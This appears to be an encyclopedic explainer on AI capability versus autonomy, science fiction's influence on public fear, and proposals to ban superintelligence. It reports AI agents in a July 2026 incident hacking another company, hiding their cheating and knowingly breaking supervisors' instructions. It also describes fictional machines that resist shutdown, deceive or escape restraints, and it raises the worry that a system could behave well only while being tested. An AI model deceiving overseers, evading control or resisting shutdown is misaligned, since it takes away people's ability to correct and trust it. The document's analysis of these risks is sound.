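# Public attitudes toward capable and autonomous AI, and the influence of science fiction

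## What capability, autonomy and a threshold mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed a human mind, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a computer program. People disagree about how capable this software should become and how much it should do without human approval. The disagreement is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper urging people to destroy their machines before the machines came to rule them. By 2026 the argument had reached opinion polls, proposed laws and AI companies' safety policies. Much of it is hard to follow because people use "powerful" and "autonomous" interchangeably.

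### Capability and autonomy

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete. Autonomy is the extent to which the system chooses and carries out actions without a human directing or approving them. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

A chess engine on an ordinary laptop plays better than any living person, so it is very capable, though only at chess. It has almost no autonomy when a player uses it for analysis, because she sets up the position and decides what to do with the move it produces. A thermostat has little capability but more autonomy. It only switches a boiler on or off according to the temperature, but it does this for years without anyone approving each switch.

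A coding agent can be both highly capable and highly autonomous. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays an example from the AI company Anthropic, where an engineer gave the model Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, each doing part of the work, and the result started up on a laptop. This is a single demonstration, described by the company that made the model, but it gives an idea of the scale of work an agent can take on.

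If the engineer had changed one setting so that the agent had to ask him before every command, its capability would have been the same, but it would have had almost no autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers decide how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy need not rise with capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The user may be another AI, which makes this definition broader than the everyday one, while public debate is mostly about human involvement. Under the paper's definition, each of the 1,000 subagents had a user, even if no human saw most of what it did.

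Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised. An agent with a browser and many other tools that must constantly check back with a person has more agency but less autonomy. Taking away an agent's tools therefore restricts it in a different way from requiring approval.

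Three more terms concern capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Polls and bills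 word it differently, and the wording can change what a respondent or legislator has agreed to.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and carmakers can both use. Feng and colleagues define five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. They hold the model, the tools and the request constant, so only the design changes. Their example is a research report, but the levels apply equally well to an errand. For example, a traveller might want three nights in Lisbon for under 700 euros and have an agent that can browse the web, read her calendar and fill in forms.

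At level 1 she is the operator. She plans the trip herself, opening an airline's site, comparing dates and picking a hotel. The agent may suggest a search, or summarise forty hotel reviews when she clicks a button, but it carries out nothing until she tells it to. She enters the card details and makes the payment.

A collaborator (level 2) shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the traveller edits it. The agent watches fares while she chooses the hotel, because she knows which part of the city she likes. If the agent keeps reloading a fare that has sold out, she takes over the browser and finishes the booking herself. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on its user's behalf, at this level.

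At level 3 the agent leads and the traveller acts as its consultant. It draws up the itinerary, then asks her about what it cannot work out alone, such as whether she would accept a six o'clock departure to save 80 euros. She can answer by message, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but she may not be able to take over the browser or edit the booking directly. The agent must consult her again when the airline's site requires her password or the payment is due.

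An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Before the agent starts, the traveller lists payment as an action that needs her consent. The agent chooses the dates, flight and hotel by itself, shows her the complete booking for 640 euros and waits for her approval. If she says no, it offers alternatives. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping, since a person who approves many such requests may stop reading them. Her list may also be incomplete. If she wrote "flight and hotel payments" and forgot about deposits, the agent may pay a non-refundable deposit without asking.

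At Level 5, she is an observer. She types one sentence, and the agent plans the trip, books it and pays with a card it already holds. If the hotel's site rejects the card, the agent tries another site or another hotel. She can read the log as it works, but she cannot change what the agent does. Her only control is an off-switch that stops everything. If she presses it after the agent has bought the flight but before it has found a room, she will have a flight and no room.

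So payment needs a human act at levels 1 to 4, but not at level 5. At level 4 it needs one only because she put it on the list. A rule against level 5 for payments would still let an agent do nearly all the work of arranging a trip. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments such as simulations and for material so complex that a user's corrections would add errors.

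Levels in different papers can have similar names but different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, who named their levels after the AI's role. In the earlier scale, "AI as a consultant" means a system that acts only when a human calls on it, whereas "user as a consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scale means an agent that runs the project and asks the human for advice.

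### What happens at a threshold

A threshold is a stated level of capability or autonomy at which development or use must stop or meet extra conditions. Two laws can set the same threshold but require very different things of a developer who reaches it.

A fixed ban forbids everyone from crossing the threshold and includes no procedure for lifting the ban. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, no amount of evidence about safe handling entitles a member state to develop a biological weapon. A conditional prohibition is a ban that lifts once stated conditions, such as proof of safety, are met. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator accepts its trial results, so the burden of proof lies with the company. How strict a conditional prohibition is depends almost entirely on its conditions. If no developer could ever meet them, it is in effect a fixed ban,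 so two people who both support "a ban until it is safe" may want very different things.

A threshold can also trigger extra safeguards without stopping the work. For example, laboratories that handle more dangerous microbes need stronger containment. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations normally takes on further duties to assess and reduce risk.

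AI companies' own thresholds tend to mix capability and autonomy. Feng and colleagues observed in 2025 that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind treated the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as AI research or earning revenue, as a sign of elevated risk. They object that a pass-or-fail result leaves out too much. If one agent earns money unaided and another fails the same test but would succeed if a user clicked "approve" once, a framework would rate the first as more dangerous, even though the risks are similar in practice.

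Their alternative is an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. The certificate would have to be renewed for a new tool or setting. To find an agent's level, they suggest running it on a task alone and then adding human help in stages until it reaches a set score. An agent that needs no help counts as level 5. But the amount of help an agent needs depends on its capability as well as its design, so the test partly measures capability, which the definition had excluded.

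### Where AI stands in late 2026

In late 2026, AI systems do a good deal of skilled work unaided, but their performance is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the assessment put the pace of AI development there at very roughly twice that of previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders cannot check this figure because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI found only a small increase in its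 own rate of progress on a similar metric. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

AI became an election issue mainly through money, electricity and jobs. Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, describe technology billionaires putting hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 US congressional elections to help candidates who favour looser oversight, while voters blamed AI for rising power bills and feared for their jobs. Voters could direct their resentment at local data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that most of the local measures to restrict data centres passed, 21 of them in Ohio,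 and that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. It also cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote. A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about superintelligence, since the voter may be thinking of the electricity bill.

### The positions and the facts in dispute

Research on what shapes such opinions relies on three ideas. Framing means describing the same subject in different words or pictures, which can change the answers people give. A pollster might call one scheduling program "AI that acts without human control" or "AI that saves nurses time", and both descriptions could be accurate. Priming means bringing something to mind just before a question to see whether it changes the answer. For example, a researcher might show half the participants a clip of a killer robot and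 then ask everyone about regulation. Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring media messages slowly shapes what people believe about the world. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed it to study heavy television viewers. Because the theory concerns long exposure, a ten-minute experiment provides little evidence for or against it.

People who argue about limits on AI fall into three broad camps, though many borrow from more than one. The first would limit capability. Its members believe a sufficiently capable system is dangerous however many approval steps its designers add, because it could deceive or outmanoeuvre the person approving its actions. The second would limit autonomy and let capability grow, as long as humans keep the consequential decisions. Its members can point to incidents such as the July 2026 attack on the software-sharing company Hugging Face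 by OpenAI's agents. The third would set no fixed limit, because its members expect any limit lawmakers set now to be outdated soon. They prefer rules for particular uses, liability for harm, or safeguards that developers adjust as they learn.

The camps disagree partly about values, which no survey or experiment will settle, and partly about three questions of fact. The first is what the public wants. Advocates of a limit claim a popular mandate, and their opponents doubt that poll answers amount to one. The second is whether science fiction causes the fear of AI. If it does, legislators have some reason to discount the fear, although a fear that came from fiction could still be correct. The third is whether anyone could measure and enforce a limit. A capability threshold needs a test that developers cannot game and evaluators can keep up to date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)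 report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

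## What science fiction has shown about capable and independent machines

People who argue about AI tend to cite the same few novels and films. Most are about machines that escape human control. Fewer are about societies that set a limit on their machines, but these are more relevant to the idea of a threshold.

Stories about capable machines are much older than the computer. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a write-up of four workshops from 2017 and 2018, traces them back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden attendants with minds and voices faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. Medieval stories about a bronze head that could answer any question ended worse, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying it. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is biological, but writers have since retold the story of a creation that turns on its maker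 many times, usually with a machine in the creature's place.

### Machines that escape control

Adams, Rottinghaus and Wallace (2016) find a similar warning in *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*: technology will one day destroy us. But the causes of disaster vary widely across these stories, and a rule that would have prevented one disaster might not have prevented another.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. The robots are artificial workers made of flesh and blood. Their owners give them all the work and later arm them to fight wars. A scientist secretly makes some of them more like people. The robots come to resent their position and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands as they do.

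In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the trouble comes from conflicting orders. The computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft and must hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who rely on it for accurate information. HAL reports a fault that does not exist. When the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the other back into the ship. The film only hints that the orders are the cause, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Stanley Kubrick, explained this in his novels.

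In two of the stories, people give a computer control of weapons. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody can interfere. Colossus joins up with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments try to separate them, and takes over the world to prevent war, the job its makers gave it. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), is also a defence computer, but it acts to preserve itself. In the backstory given in *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators try to switch it off when it becomes self-aware, and it starts a nuclear war in response.

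In *The Matrix* (1999), humans have already lost a war against machines. They blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines now farm humans for energy and keep them quiet with a simulation of ordinary life. The surviving rebels don't know which side attacked first.

*Ex Machina* (2014) is about deception. The founder of a technology company keeps an android called Ava locked in his house and invites a young employee to judge whether she has a mind. The founder is really testing whether she can use the employee to escape. Ava convinces the employee that she cares for him, and he reprograms the locks. She then kills the founder and leaves the employee trapped inside.

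HAL, Colossus and Skynet all had direct control of something lethal, so a limit on autonomy could have prevented much of the harm. Ava had to rely on a person and got what she wanted by persuading him, so her story is closer to the argument for limiting capability.

### Butler's case for stopping the machines

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) applies Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler observes that machines have improved far faster than animals or plants ever did, and that people are steadily giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power". He predicts that humans will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

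Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to feed and repair them. He also expects them to have better characters than ours, without envy or greed. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* sums up his prediction as "hostile creatures", which leaves out the kindness he expected. He objects to humans being inferior, however comfortable they might be. He calls for the destruction of every machine, without exception, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

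Nine years later, Butler published a longer and more moderate version in *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a country that destroyed most of its machinery some 500 years before the narrator arrives. The narrator's translation of the treatise that started the revolution takes up three chapters, beginning with "The Book of the Machines."

The treatise begins with consciousness. The earth was once a hot, lifeless ball, and anyone looking at it would have thought it could never produce a mind. Consciousness appeared anyway, so the fact that machines have little of it now doesn't guarantee that they will never have more. The treatise states, "I fear none of the existing machines," and identifies the danger as the speed at which they are changing. It predicts that human abilities will not keep up, and expresses doubt that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense.

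He then answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by themselves. Red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, he argues, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system, and people do for machines what the bee does for clover. He accepts that a steam engine has no will of its own, but argues that its driver has none either, since the driver stops where his employers tell him to and works because he needs food and warmth.

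The most familiar objection is that machines exist to serve us and we would discard any that failed to. He replies that a servant can become a master too gradually for anyone to notice. A person who neglects machines, or uses worse ones than his rivals, falls behind and may starve, so each person has a reason to keep improving them, whatever the effect on people as a whole.

He therefore thinks that rebelling against the machines later would be worse than rebelling early. Destroying them all is impossible, because people already depend on machines so heavily that humanity would die out in about six weeks if every machine and all knowledge of mechanics vanished. He instead proposes an immediate halt to mechanical progress and the destruction of all improvements from the previous 300 years, as a compromise from the 500 he would have preferred.

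Some of his contemporaries would be content to live as well-fed domestic animals. He has no real argument against them, and writes that he has "nothing in common" with such people. He would lose his self-respect if he thought anything could ever supersede his descendants. So even people who accepted all his predictions could still disagree about whether to stop.

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, the Erewhonians ban all machines invented in the previous 271 years. They choose that cutoff after a long quarrel over the mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which they eventually rule dangerous and which is just recent enough to be included. The ban uses a machine's age as a proxy for its capability, much as some modern laws use training compute. This rule is easy to apply, but it allows dangerous old machines and prohibits harmless new ones. It also leads to civil wars that reportedly kill half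 the population, and the opponents of machinery invent several new weapons to win them.

Butler also has another Erewhonian writer reply that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs". A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of a man's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. In this writer's view, humans now evolve mainly by adding such limbs, so destroying the machines would be a kind of amputation. The one serious danger he sees is that machines will make life so easy that the human body wastes away.

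The two Erewhonians disagree mostly about whether the machine or its user is acting. A spade is easy to describe as a limb because it does nothing until someone picks it up, but an AI agent that works unattended for eight days is harder to describe that way.

It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. In the preface to the second edition he denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in a book he would not name. In 1901 he wrote that an early article that the reply drew on had led him to a theory he later published and still thought sound. He may therefore have taken the reply more seriously than the attack.

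### Bans in *Dune* and *Neuromancer*

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after a revolt against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that Pessimists Archive connects with Butler's letter. The revolt left behind a religious commandment against making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". One character explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that other people with machines then enslaved them, so the threat she describes is mainly human. The ban has lasted because people learned to do the machines' work themselves. Advisers called Mentats train their minds to calculate like computers, and navigators guide starships using a drug that lets them see into the future. The resulting society is feudal and depends on a single planet for the drug.

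William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) depicts something closer to a modern regulator. AI systems are legal, and some hold limited citizenship, but each must be registered with an international authority named after the mathematician Alan Turing. Its officers, the Turing police, may destroy any AI that tries to make itself more intelligent, but they leave other AIs alone. Every AI has a device wired into it so that they can destroy it if necessary. This system fails in the novel because an AI called Wintermute hires humans to remove its restraints. When three Turing officers arrest one of these people, Wintermute kills the officers with garden robots and other machines it controls.

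### Asimov and the friendly machines

Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which the robot destroys its maker, and he called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they do into any other dangerous tool. His Three Laws of Robotics, first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942), are safeguards of this kind. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, allow a human to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

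Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics seldom work smoothly in his stories. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous pool. Because the robot was expensive, its makers strengthened its instinct for self-preservation. It circles the pool at the distance where that instinct balances its duty to obey, until a man puts himself in danger and the First Law, which requires robots to protect humans, overrides both. The literary scholar Kanta Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls the laws "a storytelling device", and Asimov got most of his robot plots from the gaps between them.

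In *I, Robot* (1950), Asimov also imagines a government ban on using robots on Earth except for research, and he presents it as a mistake caused by the Frankenstein complex. But in the book's last story, the computers that run the world economy decide that to protect humanity they must protect themselves, and they quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence. Nobody suffers much, and most people never notice. Asimov's heroine approves of this arrangement, though it is close to the comfortable subjection that Butler's author found unbearable.

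Friendly machines have been common in film and comics too. Robby the Robot appeared in *Forbidden Planet* in 1956 and returned a year later to defeat an evil supercomputer, according to The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*. Astro Boy, the hero of a manga Osamu Tezuka began in 1952, is a robot child whose inventor built him to replace a dead son and then rejected him. He still defends humans, often against other humans. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts aggressive Western machines like the Terminator with the friends and tools more common in Japanese fiction, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

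Some friendly machines are more capable and more independent than any of the villains. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, AIs called Minds run a civilisation in which nobody has to work, and humans live pleasantly under their care. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* describes Stanisław Lem's supercomputer Golem XIV, which stops helping its makers win wars because it finds war illogical. In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha, who turns out to be talking to thousands of people at once. She and the other systems outgrow their users and leave, harming nobody but giving humans no say in the decision.

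### Hopes, fears and how often the machine is hostile

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted these themes into pairs in 2019. Their *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* draws on 300 fictional and nonfictional works and matches four hopes with four fears. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, later turned the pairs into survey questions and explain how each hope leads to its fear:

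- Immortality and inhumanity: AI might extend life through better medicine, but a person who keeps replacing parts of herself may end up more machine than human.
- Ease and obsolescence: freedom from drudgery can turn into having no job. The owners in *R.U.R.* want the first and bring about the second.
- Gratification and alienation: an AI that meets every desire may be better company than other people, as the hero of *Her* finds for a while.
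- Dominance and uprising: a country wants AI for military strength, and the weapons turn on it. *Colossus* and *The Terminator* both follow this course.

Whether people keep control of the machine separates the hope from the fear in each pair. The same missile computer that defends people while it obeys them becomes a disaster if it stops obeying. An analysis of film subtitles presented at one of the Royal Society workshops also found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring motif in films about AI. The classification describes what people imagine but does not show how often each theme occurs.

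The percentage of villains in AI stories depends on which stories are counted, and there is no agreed list. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) mentions a 2020 search for "artificial intelligence" on the film website IMDb that returned 735 hits. Peiro, Loup and Aroles used the same website and arrived at 113 films.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list 824 works in which a robot or AI makes a good or bad decision, describe the key moments, and write alternative choices for each. Human judges then marked which choices they would want a machine to make. The fictional machines' decisions matched the judges' views 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for Google's Gemini model when it chose from the same options.

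This does not mean that four out of five fictional machines are hostile, because the judges labelled answers to only 51 questions and the researchers had selected moments of ethical decision, when a villain is most likely to do something terrible. The language model also worked from memory. In its version, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. The 824 works also include 95 scientific books. Gemini's score shows that it could recognise an acceptable answer, which is easier than acting well when something is at stake.

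### Why drama prefers a robot that rebels

Fictional AI often has a human body. One reason given at the Royal Society workshops was that films need something to show, and an actor can play a robot whose face the audience can read. Writers also tend to imagine any intelligent being as roughly human, as they did with gods and angels, and to give a machine the shape of the worker it replaces. HAL, one of the most famous exceptions, is only a voice and a red lens. Still, it would be hard to build a thriller around faceless software that wrongly turns down a loan application.

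A malevolent machine gives a story conflict. When Sermanet and colleagues had a model derive rules of conduct from *R.U.R.*, one rule forbade violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", which they attributed to the amount of conflict in science fiction. Audiences can also enjoy a catastrophe they would hate to live through. The anthropologist Beth Singler says in the University of Cambridge article that "dystopia can be fun".

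A writer who wants a machine to be a character has to let it make its own choices. If HAL needed mission control's approval to act, the people there would make the important decisions, and the film would be about them. Writers therefore tend to make machines more autonomous as they make them more capable, although engineers can adjust the two separately. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" is unusual because its plot doesn't need the machine to have a will. People live underground and depend on a single vast system for everything, until it breaks down.

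## The case for a limit on capability

Supporters of a limit on capability think human approval stops protecting anyone once a system can outwit the person who gives it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can yet verify that people would keep control of a system abler than its overseers. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI developers. As models get more powerful, she says, "it's harder to conduct oversight of them".
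2. If control failed, the harm could be irreversible. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who calls "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path.
3. People who create such a risk should have to show that their system is safe before they build it. If AI leaders admit they are losing control, Senator Bernie Sanders says in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "it is irresponsible in my view to allow them to move forward".
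4. Until they can show it, nobody should build such a system.

A person can accept the first premise without wanting a ban, and Purser's institute asks only for audits. The case for a ban also requires that the harm could be permanent and that the builders bear the burden of proof.

The worry about verification comes from how developers make AI models. Developers choose a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests, whereas engineers who design a bridge know what each beam does and can calculate the load that would break it. A test shows only how a system behaves during the test, and a system capable enough to recognise a test could behave well only until its release.

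The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives this worry some support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Investigators could read the agents' messages afterwards, so people could still find out what happened, but supporters of a limit expect a much more capable system to leave less evidence.

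Irreversibility matters because people usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. A carmaker can recall a model with faulty brakes and fix them, but nobody could fix the mistake after an accident that killed everyone or left humans permanently powerless. Sanders also compares the danger to Chernobyl and a global pandemic. Most people survive such disasters, so these comparisons support strict regulation better than they support a permanent ban.

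Even a modest risk might justify waiting to build superintelligence. Suppose that building it now has a probability *p* of causing permanent catastrophe, and that waiting would lower the probability to *q*. Let *B* be the value of success and *D* the value lost by waiting. Waiting is better when (*p* − *q*) × *B* is greater than *D*. If *B* is 100, *p* is 10% and *q* is 1%, waiting is worthwhile as long as *D* is less than 9. If safety research makes no progress, *q* equals *p* and waiting only loses value, so the case for waiting depends on the delay reducing the risk as well as on the risk being real.

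Where people place the burden of proof depends partly on which industries they think AI resembles. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who wrote the ban with Sanders, told reporters that letting companies set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". This is an exaggeration, since most software companies can release a program without permission. But drug companies, aircraft makers and nuclear power stations do need approval first, and supporters of a limit think advanced AI belongs in that group.

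### From relinquishment to a prohibition

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a similar argument in *Wired* in April 2000. His essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but using these newer technologies might take only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, though they ban weapons and leave most of biology and chemistry alone, while Joy wanted to restrict some of the research itself. He did not say at what level of capability that research should stop.

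Campaigners later proposed a specific limit in an open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, although *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for them to do so, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

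Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took a harder position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so training gives a system goals that nobody chose. In their view, a system far more capable than humans would pursue those goals at our expense and win, and we would have no chance to try again. The book's claim is narrower than its title. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, quotes the claim as applying to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding. In principle, a better science of AI could therefore change their conclusion.

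The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that also organised the 2023 letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, a month after the book appeared. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). Under the terms given in the Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

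More than 71,000 people have signed the Statement, by the Future of Life Institute's count. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right, and are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The text probably attracted so many kinds of people because it is short. The preamble mentions dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, and someone worried about only one of them can still sign. It also doesn't say how anyone would enforce the prohibition, or who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

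Lifting the prohibition would require both scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and buy-in from a public that wants it. If every expert judged a system safe and the public still objected, the prohibition would stay. Samuel Butler's anti-machine author, who could not bear the thought of anything superseding his descendants, would have objected however good the evidence of safety was.

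### Caps on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would apply lighter rules to tools that lack one of the three. He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training a model and a second cap of 10²⁰ operations per second on running one. A training cap alone would not stop a developer with more hardware from running a model faster or running more copies of it. A computer working at the second cap would take 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, to perform the 10²⁷ operations allowed for training.

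MIRI's draft treaty has a much lower cap. Countries led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of an existing model to 10²³. They would also monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach the training cap. MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence, which it defines as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people have developed proper safeguards, and it accepts that this could take decades.

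GPT-4 is a useful comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Compared with GPT-4 | Effect above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | One twentieth | Forbidden |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Half | Paused until federal rules exist |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Fifty times | Forbidden |

The highest limit in the table is a thousand times the lowest, although all three proposals come from people who fear the same thing. Aguirre set his cap above the largest training runs known at the time, which left developers some room to train larger models. MIRI's proposal sets the cap far below the compute used to train models that people already use. It would let people keep using today's safe applications but stop developers from building anything more capable. A low cap makes sense if nobody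 knows where the danger begins and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that 10²⁴ is the right limit rather than 10²⁶.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, and introduced the bill later that month. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less advanced systems.

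The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A model as good as a professional at law, medicine and programming might have met that definition. By 23 September, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition covered systems that exceeded human performance "across most domains", as well as any that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that only designed viruses might qualify under the second criterion.

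The ban also covers systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report, adds evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

This list could matter more than the definition of superintelligence, because some existing models arguably have several of these abilities. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and the press release describes federal scientists supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model by removing the listed ability. But nobody has a reliable way to remove the ability to deceive from a model that can write a convincing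 story.

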